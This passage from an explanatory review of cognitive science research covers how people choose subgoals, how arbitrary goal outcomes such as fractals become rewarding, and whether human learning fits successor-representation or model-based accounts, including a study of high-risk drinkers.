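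Nothing in the training rewarded planning with less effort. People might likewise aim for central places because good routes have often taken them there, and save effort as a by-product. An experimenter could test this by adding dead ends to one side of a map that participants have already learned. This would make that side take longer to search without changing the shortest routes between the places they need to visit. Some of their subgoals should move if they take search effort into account, but stay where they were if they rely on a preference learned from past routes.

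### Building block towers

In the navigation task, a participant could undo any move by going back. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, studied a task with permanent mistakes. Participants rebuilt the outline of a virtual tower from rectangular blocks that they could not move once placed, and a subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower to complete next. The researchers defined its utility as:

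U = P − λC

P is the proportion of the tower that the subgoal completes. C is how much planning the subgoal takes, measured as the number of states checked by a search that always continues from the most complete tower it has found so far. λ sets how much C matters relative to P. In a first experiment, C correlated at 0.56 with how long people took to plan each subgoal.

A second group saw pairs of subgoals of equal size and was asked to choose the one that seemed easier to complete quickly. They picked the easier one 72.6% of the time and took 6.7 seconds on average. Earlier participants had needed 10.3 seconds to plan just one such subgoal, so people can judge difficulty without working out a full solution. Because participants were following instructions, their choices do not show that people prefer easy subgoals.

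The last experiment is more direct evidence about preference. Two samples of 100 people chose between first subgoals that were about equally large and equally hard, but that left the rest of the tower easier or harder to plan. This time they had to finish the tower. In both samples, models that included future planning effort predicted the choices better than a model based only on the next subgoal. All the models still fell well short of the best possible prediction, and about a quarter of participants said they never or rarely considered future effort.

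Simulations on 500 towers suggest why looking ahead is worthwhile. A planner that considered only the next subgoal made a choice that left the rest of the tower impossible to build in 68% of cases. Considering the next two subgoals reduced this to 17%, but required evaluating about 1,141 possible subgoals on average instead of 111. Choosing subgoals can thus use up much of the computation they save.

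Binder and colleagues supplied the subgoals themselves and acknowledged that they had not tested whether people use such subgoals when left to themselves.

### Reusing parts of a plan

Researchers usually see only a person's actions and have to guess how the person grouped them. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) had people write their plans as programs. Participants programmed a robot to switch on all the lights on a grid, using five basic actions and up to four subroutines, which are short sequences that a program can call repeatedly. The analysis covered 171 people with little or no programming training. Each person was given ten tasks and could earn a $0.40 bonus for writing the shortest program for a task, or a smaller bonus for a longer one.

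People favored programs that reused a subroutine more, even over others of the same length, so they were not simply looking for the shortest program. In one task, a common program called the same subroutine (walk three squares and switch on a light) three times. A rarer program was just as short and made the robot take fewer steps, but it called its subroutine only twice. In another task, a common program was longer than a rarer one, so the people who wrote it lost part of their bonus. Perhaps they never found the shorter program, but the preference for reuse held across the data as a whole.

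In the researchers' model, each use of a subroutine raises the probability of using it again. After *n* calls, of which nₖ went to subroutine *k*, the probability that the next call goes to *k* is nₖ / (n + α), and the probability of creating a new subroutine is α / (n + α). If α is 1 and both calls so far went to the same subroutine, the next call goes to it with probability 2/3, and if it does, the probability for the following call is 3/4. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this model scored 26,987, against 33,582 for the shortest-program account and 31,769 for one in which people minimise the robot's steps. A model that combined reuse with few steps scored best, at 25,680.

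These results call for caution because showing empty slots for subroutines on the screen can encourage people to use them. The researchers also tidied 52% of the programs before the analysis, partly by inserting existing subroutines wherever they fitted. Without the tidying, the reuse model still beat the shortest-program account, but the fitted α rose from about 4 to 68, a value that strongly favours creating new subroutines over repeating old ones.

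The common programs were also quicker to write and needed fewer test runs, which fits the idea that people choose structures that are easy to think about. Each task in this study started with a blank program. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models reuse from one task to the next. In its model, parts that recur across sequences take fewer resources to use in later ones. If people plan like this, two people with the same goal and map may pursue different subgoals because they solved different problems beforehand.

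### What a subgoal reveals about a person

Suppose the town also has an alley that makes the walk to the post office two moves shorter than going through the café, but finding the alley route takes five more units of search. The planning-cost model predicts that the woman will go by the café. An observer who assumes that planning takes no effort would conclude that the café itself is worth at least two moves to her. He would give the café a positive intrinsic value, *r(o)*, in the formula for the value of a means, when its true value may be zero.

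This adds a third way for the value of a means to change. In the flu example, vaccination lost value when either the end or the causal link changed, but the café can lose value while both stay the same. If the woman's phone starts planning routes for her, she no longer has a reason to aim for the café, even though she cares just as much about the letter and already knew where every street leads. If she keeps going there, the observer has more reason to think she likes the café, although this might also be a habit.

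The same problem affects any attempt to infer goals from behaviour. *Approximate planning in spatial search* found that people plan only a limited distance ahead in spatial tasks, and noted that this matters for AI systems that infer goals from human planning. Splitting a problem into subgoals can also hide actions that would serve several of them at once, as Correa, Callaway and colleagues point out in *Compositional subgoal representations*. This is another reason people may overlook a shared means.

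### From mazes to life goals

Tasks like these may be weak evidence about life goals. The experimenters supplied the end, and participants could tell when they had reached it, but a goal such as being healthy has no finishing point. The navigation graphs had only eight states, every move had a certain result, and the whole session took about 17 minutes. Someone choosing a career doesn't know every option or where it will lead, and she may change her goal along the way. Many of her subgoals, such as getting a degree, come from her family or society. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) partly addresses this gap. It collected single-player games that people had invented as goals for themselves and built a model that generates new ones. When the model's games were of kinds that people had also invented, human evaluators could not tell them from human-made games. But these goals were still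 playful and had a score, which a career does not have.

The artificiality has a purpose. In the navigation experiment, the states were arbitrary icons, and which icon stood for a state made little difference to people's choices. People had almost no reason to care about one state more than another, yet they consistently preferred some as subgoals. This is good evidence that the structure of a task can produce subgoals without any difference in what people care about. These studies cannot show how many of the subgoals in a person's life arise this way.

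To answer it, researchers would need to follow people pursuing ends of their own, such as changing careers or buying a home. They could first ask each person how much she cares about the end, what steps she believes would lead to it, and how much she would want each step for its own sake. They could then give half the participants a detailed plan or an adviser to do the planning, and ask everyone the same questions again later. If the effort of planning had shaped someone's subgoals, she should drop or replace some of them once planning becomes easy, while her end and her beliefs about what leads to it stay the same. She should keep the steps she wants for their own sake. The second round of questions is needed because an adviser might also change her beliefs about the steps, and a change of subgoals would then show only that she had learned something about what leads to her end.

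## How a goal makes a neutral outcome rewarding

Once someone adopts a goal, even an arbitrary icon like those in the navigation experiment, reaching it may work as a reward and make them more likely to repeat whatever got them there. Psychologists traditionally recognise two kinds of reward. Primary rewards, such as food and water, meet biological needs, and secondary rewards, such as money and points, become rewarding through repeated association with primary ones. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that these two kinds are not enough, because people can also treat a new and meaningless outcome as a reward as soon as it matches their current goal.

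### Learning from pictures instead of points

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) compared how people learn from points and from fractals, which are abstract computer-generated images. In one condition, good choices tended to earn points. In the other, the researchers told participants which fractal was the goal, and good choices tended to produce that fractal. Participants saw each goal fractal only once, so they could not have learned to associate it with anything pleasant.

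A standard learning rule shows why this is puzzling:

new value of an action = old value + α × (r − old value)

Here *r* is the reward received, α is the learning rate, and the difference in brackets is the *reward prediction error*. Suppose someone values an action at 0.4 and has a learning rate of 0.5. If the action earns a point, *r* is 1 and the value rises to 0.7. Long experience with scores can explain why a point counts as 1. When the outcome is a fractal she has never seen before, she can't rely on experience, so she has to remember the goal, compare it with what appears and assign the reward of 1 herself if they match.

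Participants learned from fractals, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals for both in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger that neuroscientists link to reward prediction errors. These signals were more reliable in people whose prefrontal cortex, which helps keep goals in mind, responded more strongly when they first saw the goal. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the prefrontal response produced the reward signal. In one reward area, the dorsomedial striatum, the signal for fractals was not statistically significant, but a comparison across the whole brain showed no difference between fractals and points.

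In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins adapted the task to find out why people learn less well from pictures. Students learned which of three keys went with each of six images. Before each response, they saw a goal fractal and a nongoal fractal, or +1 and +0 in the points blocks. The correct key always produced the goal. Students also pressed a separate key to "collect" each goal, which showed whether they had recognised it.

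When the fractals changed on every trial, 90 students chose correctly 65% of the time with fractals and 79% with points. Guessing would give 33%. Another 93 students had the same goal fractal throughout, and they chose correctly 76% of the time with fractals and 79% with points. Failure to recognise the goal explains little of the gap between fractals and points. The 2025 preprint of *Reward function compression*, which re-analysed the data, reports that 95% of the students' collecting responses were correct even when the fractals changed.

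Working memory, the limited store of information a person is currently using, is a better candidate. Remembering a new goal may take up capacity that would otherwise help someone remember which key goes with which image. The difference between changing and fixed goals supports this, although fixed goals also gave students more practice with one picture. Evidence from differences between people is weaker. An early version of *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, by McDougle and colleagues, reported that an independent test of executive function was selectively related to learning from goals. In the follow-up by Molinaro and Collins, working memory test scores correlated with the learning rate for fractals at 0.39, but also with the rate for points at 0.47.

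### A rule for success instead of a list

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (October 2026), Molinaro and Collins proposed that practice reduces this burden by simplifying the reward function. At first, a person keeps specific goal pictures in working memory and checks each outcome against them. If the goals have something in common, she can keep only the shared feature, store it in long-term memory and eventually apply it without effort. This simplifies her test for success, but she still has to learn which key achieves it.

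The second of their six experiments used eight figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. The table gives an example of each type of block.

| Figure | Compressible block | Incompressible block |
|---|---|---|
| Full orange diamond | Goal | Goal |
| Full orange circle | Goal | Nongoal |
| Full green diamond | Goal | Nongoal |
| Full green circle | Goal | Goal |
| Empty orange diamond | Nongoal | Nongoal |
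| Empty orange circle | Nongoal | Goal |
| Empty green diamond | Nongoal | Goal |
| Empty green circle | Nongoal | Nongoal |

Both columns contain four goals. In the compressible block, a person can replace the whole list with one rule, "full figures are goals". In the incompressible block, changing any one feature turns a goal into a nongoal, so a person has to check all three features and might as well memorise the four figures.

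A rule also covers outcomes that nobody has listed. Someone using the rule would count a full red star as a success, while someone with only a list would have no answer. But a rule can also count the wrong outcomes as successes. A person who reduces "get healthy" to "walk 10,000 steps" would count a day of walking on a sprained ankle as a success. Molinaro and Collins connect their idea to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people drift towards a simple measure at the expense of the richer value it stands for. Molinaro and Collins have not yet tested how people judge new outcomes, which would be the most direct way to tell whether people use a rule or a list.

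### How strong the evidence for compression is

In the first experiment, 54 students had one, two, three or four pairs of goal and nongoal fractals in a block. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose, by about 11 percentage points between one pair and four, based on the fitted slope. Students needed to remember only one pair on each trial, and they recognised goals equally well in all the blocks, so the extra pairs seem to have lowered accuracy because students were keeping track of the whole set. Even with one pair, they learned less well from the fractals than from points, by 0.41 standard deviations.

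In the experiment with geometric figures, 51 students learned better in the compressible blocks, by 0.54 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 percentage points, so the benefit could be small. Both types of block had the same number of goals and showed them equally often, which rules out repetition as the explanation. But students also recognised goals much better in the compressible blocks, by 1.40 standard deviations, so they might have learned better because their feedback was clearer. When Molinaro and Collins controlled for recognition errors the last time a student had seen the same image, the odds of a correct choice were still about 1.7 times higher in the compressible blocks.

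Two further experiments, each with 51 students, tested other explanations. In one, some goal pictures recurred more often than others. If a picture gained value each time it served as the goal, students should have learned better from pictures that recurred more often, but accuracy was 64%, 61% and 66% for pictures that recurred on 25%, 50% and 75% of trials. In the other, some pictures were goals on half of their trials and nongoals on the rest. Accuracy was 55% with these pictures and 62% with pictures whose labels never changed, a difference that would not be expected if students had relied only on the current label. These results show that a goal's history affects learning and that repetition alone does not explain the effect. They fit compression, but neither experiment varied whether the goals had a simple rule.

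The model comparison gives more limited support. All the models used a learning rule like the one above, with additions for forgetting and for repeating earlier responses. Among the models that let one parameter differ between conditions, the one that varied the learning rate fit best. Molinaro and Collins then tied the learning rate to how quickly each student collected goals in a block, which they took as a sign of how easily the student recognised success. They compared fit using the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. This simpler model fit better than the one whose learning rate differed between conditions, by 5.95 points in the experiment with geometric figures but by only 0.91 points in the experiment with fractals, which was not significant. It also fit better than models that tied choice errors to collecting speed, or the learning rate to the speed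 of choosing.

None of these models contains a process that turns examples into a rule. They show that students learned faster in conditions where they recognised success faster. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that learning could instead have sped up recognition, because someone who already knows the right key expects the goal and is ready to collect it.

### A prediction error at the subgoal

A learner with several subgoals might need to know how well she is doing on each. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* meets this need by giving her a subroutine for each subgoal. Reaching a subgoal produces a *pseudo-reward*, which trains the subroutine but does not count towards the total reward she is trying to maximise. For example, adding cream to coffee could produce a pseudo-reward even if only drinking the coffee is rewarding.

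Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the corresponding prediction errors in a video game. Players drove a truck to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. On some trials the package jumped before the truck reached it. The researchers could move the package farther from the truck without changing the total distance to the house by moving it along an ellipse with the truck and the house as its foci.

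Suppose the truck is 4 steps from the package and 10 steps from the house by way of the package. In the researchers' model, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. After one step, the player expects the distances to be 3 and 9. If the package jumps so that it is 5 steps away but the total is still 9, the errors are:

- for the delivery: 0.9 × 0.9⁹ − 0.9¹⁰ = 0
- for the package: 0.9 × 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁴ = −0.12

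A learner rewarded only at the house should not react to this jump, while one with a subgoal at the package should register a setback. As a control, other jumps moved the package without changing either distance.

In nine people, scalp electrodes recorded a more negative response to the setbacks than to the control jumps, similar to the known response to disappointing outcomes. In a brain-scanning study of 30 people, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to disappointing outcomes, rose with the size of the predicted setback. A second scanning study, of 14 people, used jumps that brought the package closer and found that activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, but not in the left.

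These results would mean little if players simply enjoyed picking up packages, so another 22 people were asked to choose between two packages at different distances. They strongly preferred the one that gave the shorter total journey, and the distance to the package itself had no detectable influence. The package seems to have had no reward of its own, at least when people were deciding what to do. In the formula for the value of a means, its *r(o)* would be zero, even though a setback in reaching it produced a reward-like signal in the brain. Such a signal is therefore poor evidence that someone wants a thing for its own sake.

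The samples were small, and the people who chose between packages were not the ones who had their brains scanned. Shifts of attention could also have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because areas that control eye movements responded to jumps in general and their activity did not vary with the size of the setback.

### Choosing the worst item

Researchers who study decisions usually ask people to choose the item they like best. That makes the most rewarding item also the one that best fits the task, so a brain signal that follows one will follow the other. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* by asking people to choose either the best or the worst item. They ran three behavioural studies and one brain-scanning study.

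People choosing the best item usually decide faster when the options are all attractive. But when Frömer and colleagues asked people to choose the worst item, attractive options slowed them down, which suggests that attractiveness itself doesn't cause the faster choices. Brain activity that researchers had usually interpreted as a response to reward also mostly tracked how well the options fit the current goal. The team did find separate signals of expected reward, so the goal had not replaced ordinary liking.

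### When people set the goal themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) suggests that people also set their own goals, such as getting the best option available. Someone might buy chocolate ice cream and then discover that the cart also had pistachio, which she likes even more. The chocolate tastes the same, but she may enjoy it less because she has missed her goal.

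Their model combines the two sources of satisfaction:

total reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × objective reward

The goal signal is 1 if she got the best available option and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight she gives it. The main alternative, *range adaptation*, has no goal. It rescales each outcome to its position between the worst and best outcomes available in that setting:

rescaled reward = (outcome − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

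Both can explain an odd result in data that Bavard and colleagues had collected from 800 people. In one pair of options, the better one gave 1 point 75% of the time. In another pair, the worse one gave 10 points 25% of the time. When these two options later appeared together, people chose the 10-point option only 42% of the time, although it averaged 2.5 points and the 1-point option averaged 0.75.

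Under range adaptation, a win counts as 1 in either pair, so the options seem worth 0.75 and 0.25. For the goal model, suppose that 10 points count as 1 and 1 point as 0.1, that ω is one half, and that only wins produce the goal signal. A win is then worth 0.55 on the first option and 1 on the second. Multiplying these values by the chances of winning gives 0.41 and 0.25, so the goal model also gives a higher value to the option that earns fewer points.

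The accounts differ more clearly about middling outcomes. If three options pay 14, 50 and 86 points, range adaptation places the middle one halfway, at 0.5. The goal model gives it no goal signal because a better option was available. On the same scale with equal weights, it would be worth 0.25.

Across seven data sets, the goal model explained behaviour at least as well as range adaptation. It did better than range adaptation in a new preregistered experiment, its replication and a control version. But in the data from 800 people, the goal model accounted for an estimated 34% of participants, range adaptation for 19%, and three other models for the rest. Nobody asked these participants what they were aiming for, so their private goals are inferred from how well a model with goals fits their choices.

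### Do goal outcomes only stand for payment or approval?

A goal fractal might be rewarding only because it stands for something people already want, perhaps money or the researcher's approval. In that case, it would be an ordinary means, and these experiments would add little to what is known about reward.

Payment probably doesn't explain the results of the fractal experiments at Berkeley, because students received course credit for taking part and didn't earn more by producing more goal fractals. The delivery task is stronger evidence against this explanation. Some players earned ten cents per delivery, but players' brains responded to changes in the distance to the package even when the distance to that payment stayed the same.

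Past association with reward is also an unlikely explanation, since people learned from fractals they had never seen before. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins told people on some blocks that their goal was +0 instead of +1. If experience had fixed the meaning of points, people should have learned to avoid the keys that produced +0. Instead, the 90 participants chose correctly 77% of the time when the goal was +0, compared with 83% when it was +1.

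The desire for approval is harder to rule out. The researchers had labelled the fractal or the zero as the goal, so producing it also meant following instructions. Choosing the worst item has the same problem. The delivery task avoids part of this problem, because players were told only to complete deliveries, and a setback at the package did not make them worse at that. Participants were not told to adopt the goals in the ice cream model either, but they may still have assumed that researchers wanted them to find the best option. A better test would let people choose their own goal picture in private, keep no record of their choice, and pay everyone the same. If they still learned to produce the picture, a desire for approval could not explain it.

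People may also use goal outcomes as information without finding them rewarding. A student can learn from a fractal that she pressed the right key, and remember this without feeling any pleasure. Pan and colleagues found that working memory combined with habit explained learning better than working memory combined with reinforcement learning, for +1 as well as for +0.

People's own reports, like the brain signals, are some evidence that goal outcomes are more than information. Students with a fixed goal fractal began with almost no preference between it and the nongoal fractal. By the end they rated it 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale. The change is small, and students may have felt they ought to like the picture more because they knew it was the goal.

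### What remains of a fixed reward function

A single reward function that never changes, which many models of learning assume, fits these results poorly. Some pictures were goals on half of their trials and nongoals on the rest. An observer who assigned each picture a fixed value would give all of these the same middling value, and so could not predict which one a student would work for next.

He could repair the model by including the current goal as an input. The function would then assign 1 to any outcome that matches the goal and 0 to any other, and it would never need to change. But he would have to find out the goal each time, and the function would not explain why the student had adopted it. In their review, Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal like any other decision. For example, someone might aim to become a doctor partly for the salary and the comforts it would buy. They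 admit that this makes the theory somewhat circular, because goals determine what is rewarding while past rewards influence which goals people choose.

The experiments are therefore evidence that the reward people get from an outcome can change, but not that their ends change. A student may work for a purple fractal in one block and a yellow one in the next because throughout she wants to do well at the task, or just to get her course credit. To find out whether the student had come to value a fractal in itself, a researcher would have to end the task and see whether she still tried to produce it.

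## Learning that a reward has changed or that a path has changed

In the flu example, vaccination loses its value if flu turns out to be harmless or if the vaccine turns out to be useless. Someone who followed the formula for the value of a means would adjust to either discovery at once. In 2017 Ida Momennejad, Evan Russek and colleagues tested whether people do this. They changed either what an outcome was worth or which steps led to it, and measured how much each change affected people's preference between two starting points. People adjusted after both changes, but more fully after a change in worth. In October 2026 a larger study found a much bigger difference between the two adjustments, and a result that contradicts the standard explanation.

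### Learn, relearn and choose again

The first experiment consisted of 20 short games. In each game, participants saw six pictures arranged in two sequences of three, with a reward at the end of each sequence. Suppose a lemon leads to a bridge and then to a violin, which pays $10, while a fox leads to a lighthouse and then to a kettle, which pays $1. A game had three phases:

1. *Learning.* Participants watched both sequences from the beginning and then rated which starting picture they preferred, the lemon or the fox.
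2. *Relearning.* Participants watched sequences that began at the bridge or the lighthouse. In eight games the payments had swapped, so the violin now paid $1 and the kettle $10. In another eight the links had swapped, so the bridge now led to the kettle and the lighthouse to the violin. In the remaining four nothing had changed.
3. *Test.* Participants rated the lemon and the fox again.

Either swap makes the fox the better starting picture, and by the same amount. Neither the lemon nor the fox appeared during relearning, so to change her preference, a participant had to combine an old fact (the lemon leads to the bridge) with a new one (the bridge now leads to $1).

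The researchers also checked whether participants were learning the new facts by asking them, after every five pictures, which of the two middle pictures they preferred. Relearning ended once participants had picked the better one three times, or after 20 pictures.

### A stored prediction of where things lead

A model-free learner has only a stored value for the lemon and cannot correct it until she meets the lemon again, so she would fail after both swaps. A model-based learner would follow the links one at a time from the lemon to its new payment and succeed after both. Most earlier experiments changed only rewards, and researchers took success as a sign of model-based evaluation. But a learner who uses the *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, would succeed in those experiments too.

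For each starting state *s*, this learner stores how often she expects to visit every state *s′*, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = P(s₀ = s′) + γ P(s₁ = s′) + γ² P(s₂ = s′) + …

Here s₀ is the starting state itself, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. She keeps a separate record, R(s′), of the immediate reward in each state. To value a starting point, she multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward found there and adds up the results:

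V(s) = the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all states s′

With γ at 0.9, her stored predictions for the lemon and the bridge are:

| Starting from | Lemon | Bridge | Violin | Kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Bridge, before the links swap | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bridge, after the links swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

At first she values the lemon at 0.81 × $10 = $8.10 and the fox at 0.81 × $1 = $0.81. When the payments swap, she updates her record of the rewards and immediately values the lemon at $0.81 and the fox at $8.10.

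After the links swap, she sees the bridge lead to the kettle and corrects her predictions for the bridge. But she has not seen the lemon again, so its row in the table still predicts the violin. The violin still pays $10, so she still values the lemon at $8.10, even though she expects to see the bridge straight after the lemon and values the bridge at only $0.90.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated a learner with a successor representation in two classic rat maze problems, one where the reward changes and one where the path changes. The learner could head straight for food that appeared in a maze it had already explored, but it could not work out the detour when a barrier blocked its usual corridor.

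### What people did with the pictures

The researchers recruited 69 people and analysed the 58 who had learned the task and paid attention. They scored each game by how far the participant's preference had moved towards the newly better starting picture, with 0 meaning no change and 1 a complete reversal. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reports average scores of 0.52 after the payments swapped and 0.45 after the links swapped. The difference is small but statistically significant. Preferences did not move reliably in either direction in games where nothing had changed, so forgetting and careless answers cannot explain the results.

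None of the three kinds of learner would produce this pattern alone. A model-free learner would score 0 after both swaps, and a model-based learner would score the same after both. A mix of the two would score lower than a purely model-based learner, but still the same after both swaps. A learner using only the successor representation would score 0 after the links swapped, but people scored well above 0.

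Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine successor predictions with model-based evaluation. In the simplest version of this mixture, each source contributes a fixed share of the rating, and only the model-based share responds when the links swap. The score after the links swapped (0.45) was 87% of the score after the payments swapped (0.52), so successor predictions would make up 13% of the mixture. On these figures, people relied mostly on something more flexible than the successor representation. The mixture doesn't explain why people also stopped well short of a full reversal when the payments swapped. The researchers suggested that some model-free evaluation might be lowering both scores.

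Participants also took longer to give their final rating after the links swapped than after the payments swapped. This would make sense if people turned to slower, step-by-step evaluation when their stored predictions were out of date.

In the checks during relearning, participants reached the required three correct answers no sooner when payments had swapped than when links had swapped. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the gap in scores, that people use only model-based evaluation but learn new links less well than new payments. The second experiment included a more direct test of this explanation.

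### The castle and the policy condition

In the second experiment, people chose their own route through a castle. From room 1 they could enter room 2 or room 3, each of which led to two of the three treasure rooms (rooms 4, 5 and 6). At first room 6 had the most treasure, and only room 3 led to it, so participants learned to begin by entering room 3. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had failed to learn the best choices in at least one condition.

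During relearning, participants started from later rooms and never saw room 1. Each person went through four conditions, in a new castle each time:

- *Reward*: the best treasure room within reach of room 2 became the richest of all.
- *Path*: the available doors changed so that only room 2 led to room 6.
- *Policy*: the poorest treasure room, which participants had had no reason to visit, became the richest, and they could reach it through room 2.
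- *Control*: room 6 became even richer.

Participants then made a single choice from room 1. In every condition except the control, they should have switched to room 2.

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and successor predictions depend on the policy a person was following when she learned them. Suppose room 2 leads to room 4, which has 1 coin, and room 5, which has 3. A person who always picks room 5 learns a prediction for room 2 that gives room 5 a weight near 1 and room 4 a weight near 0. If room 4 then gains 20 coins, she multiplies them by nearly 0, and room 2 seems about as good as before. In the reward condition, the extra coins appear in the room she was already choosing, so she multiplies them by nearly 1.

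The policy condition separates the two explanations because it changes an amount of treasure but no links. If people learn amounts more easily than links, they should do as well in the policy condition as in the reward condition. If they rely on successor predictions, they should do about as badly as in the path condition.

The results supported successor predictions. The odds of switching to room 2 were about 2.2 times as high in the reward condition as in the path condition, and 1.9 times as high as in the policy condition. The path and policy conditions did not differ reliably (p = 0.58), but each person made only one test choice per condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. In all three conditions, far more people switched than in the control condition, so here too people partly took each kind of change into account when choosing at the start.

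### A larger study with hidden cash

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) extended the castle task to study drinking. The evidence in people is mixed on whether addiction involves a shift towards habit, as some researchers think. Musial and colleagues suspected that standard tests miss a subtler kind of inflexibility. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* proposes one such kind, in which a person's stored predictions cover only a few goals, such as the bar, and no longer change with experience.

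The team tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers according to a standard questionnaire. Half of each group searched virtual apartments for hidden cash, and the other half explored virtual bars to collect glasses of their favourite drink. Each environment had ten rooms and four possible routes. Participants made 24 learning trips, taking each route once in the first four. They then made nine relearning trips that began partway through. Finally, they made five test choices from the first room with no feedback.

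Besides reward, path, policy and control conditions, the study had a *goal-state* condition, in which a new reward appeared in a room that had always been empty but led to a rewarded one. A learner with ordinary successor predictions should adjust to this, because she has often passed through the room. The table shows which changes each kind of learner should take into account when choosing at the start, and what people did. The last column covers the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartments.

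| What changed | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based | People in the castle | People in the apartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in a place often visited | No | Yes | Yes | Most switching | Yes |
| New reward in an empty place on a familiar route (goal-state) | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| New reward in a place rarely visited (policy) | No | No | Yes | Less switching | Yes |
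| Links between places (path) | No | No | Yes | Less switching | No more than control |

After a path change, these participants were not reliably more likely to switch routes than in the control condition, where nothing relevant had changed (odds ratio 1.30, p = 0.86). In the picture and castle tasks, by contrast, people had adjusted at least partly to new links. Across all 520 participants, people did switch more often after a path change than in the control condition, but the increase was much smaller than after a reward change.

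The policy result was more surprising because participants adjusted to a new reward in a rarely visited room about as well as to one in a familiar room. People relying on ordinary successor predictions should not be able to do this. Musial and colleagues considered whether participants had visited the room often enough during learning to have predictions about it. But participants had taken the worst route on only about 1% of learning trips, and those who took it more often did not adjust better.

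### Two explanations that remain

People may be model-based but learn links more slowly than rewards, a simple explanation that the castle task seemed to have ruled out. Suppose each experience moves a participant's estimate of a reward nine tenths of the way to the new figure, but moves her belief about a link only one tenth of the way. After three experiences, her estimate of the reward is almost exactly right, but she still gives the old link a probability of 73%. She would adjust to any new reward, wherever it was, but keep choosing the old route after a path change.

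The other possibility is a successor representation that doesn't depend on the routes a person prefers. During the first four trips, when they had to take every route once, participants may have formed predictions that assumed they would choose at random. In that case, a participant entering the left-hand door would expect to take each of the two routes behind it half the time. A new reward of €45 on the route she normally ignores would add €22.50 to the value of that door, ignoring discounting. If her predictions were based on her usual route, the reward would add almost nothing. She would still fail to adjust to a path change, because she has never followed the new links from the first room.

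Musial and colleagues favour the second explanation, especially a version that includes some model-free evaluation. It fitted the choices somewhat better. For low-risk drinkers in the apartments, a reduced form scored 141 on a measure of fit where lower is better, against 148 for the model-based learner that learned links slowly. Adding a model-free component lowered the score to 129. But the team turned to this explanation only after its planned models had failed, and the better fit doesn't rule out the model-based explanation.

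Response times are harder to interpret. Low-risk drinkers in the apartments chose faster after path changes (529 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (576) or policy changes (596). Musial and colleagues argue that a model-based learner would still have to work through the links after a path change, whereas someone with stored predictions would choose easily because nothing she uses to calculate the values had changed. But someone who had barely registered the new links would choose just as easily, because she would see no reason to reconsider. In the picture task, people were slower after path changes. Both results can be right if people in the picture task often noticed that their old preference needed correcting and people in the apartments rarely did.

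The apartment task makes it difficult to tell whether people noticed that a path had changed. The later rooms offered only one action each, so participants made no choices during relearning that could show what they had learned. They met each new link three times, and nobody asked them where it led. An experimenter could ask this just before the test. If participants named the new room correctly and still chose the old route, slow learning of links would be a poor explanation. Musial and colleagues suggest giving people more relearning trips. After path changes, more trips from the later rooms would help a model-based learner, but no number of them would help someone relying on successor predictions.

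The apartment study therefore weakens the case for ordinary successor predictions, even though it found a larger gap between reward and path changes. Much of that case rested on people's difficulty with the policy condition in the castle, and people did not have this difficulty in the apartments. The early trips along every route may explain why, since the castle task did not require them. Testing the same castle with and without such trips would show whether they do.

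### What changed in the bars

High-risk drinkers did not rely more on successor predictions than low-risk drinkers did, though the team had expected them to. Both groups adjusted less to new rewards in the bars than in the apartments, so their responses to reward and path changes differed less there. The odds of switching were about 73 times as high after a reward change as after a path change in the apartments, but only about 9 times as high in the bars.

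Musial and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards model-free evaluation. In their best-fitting model, the weight on successor predictions fell from 0.69 in the apartments to 0.63 in the bars, with the remaining weight on stored values. Lower motivation probably doesn't explain the shift, because people had learned the best routes equally well in both settings and made no more errors in the control condition. The researchers speculate that people who drink have found their mental maps unreliable around alcohol and so fall back on what has worked before.

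The bar and apartment versions differed in more than their association with alcohol. Participants collected drinks in the bars and cash in the apartments, and a drink on a screen may motivate people less than money to rethink a route. More participants also lived in Germany in the bar version (102 of 260) than in the apartment version (67 of 260). Testing a setting that offered some other treat, such as a bakery, would help to show whether alcohol was responsible.

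### How people acquire the predictions

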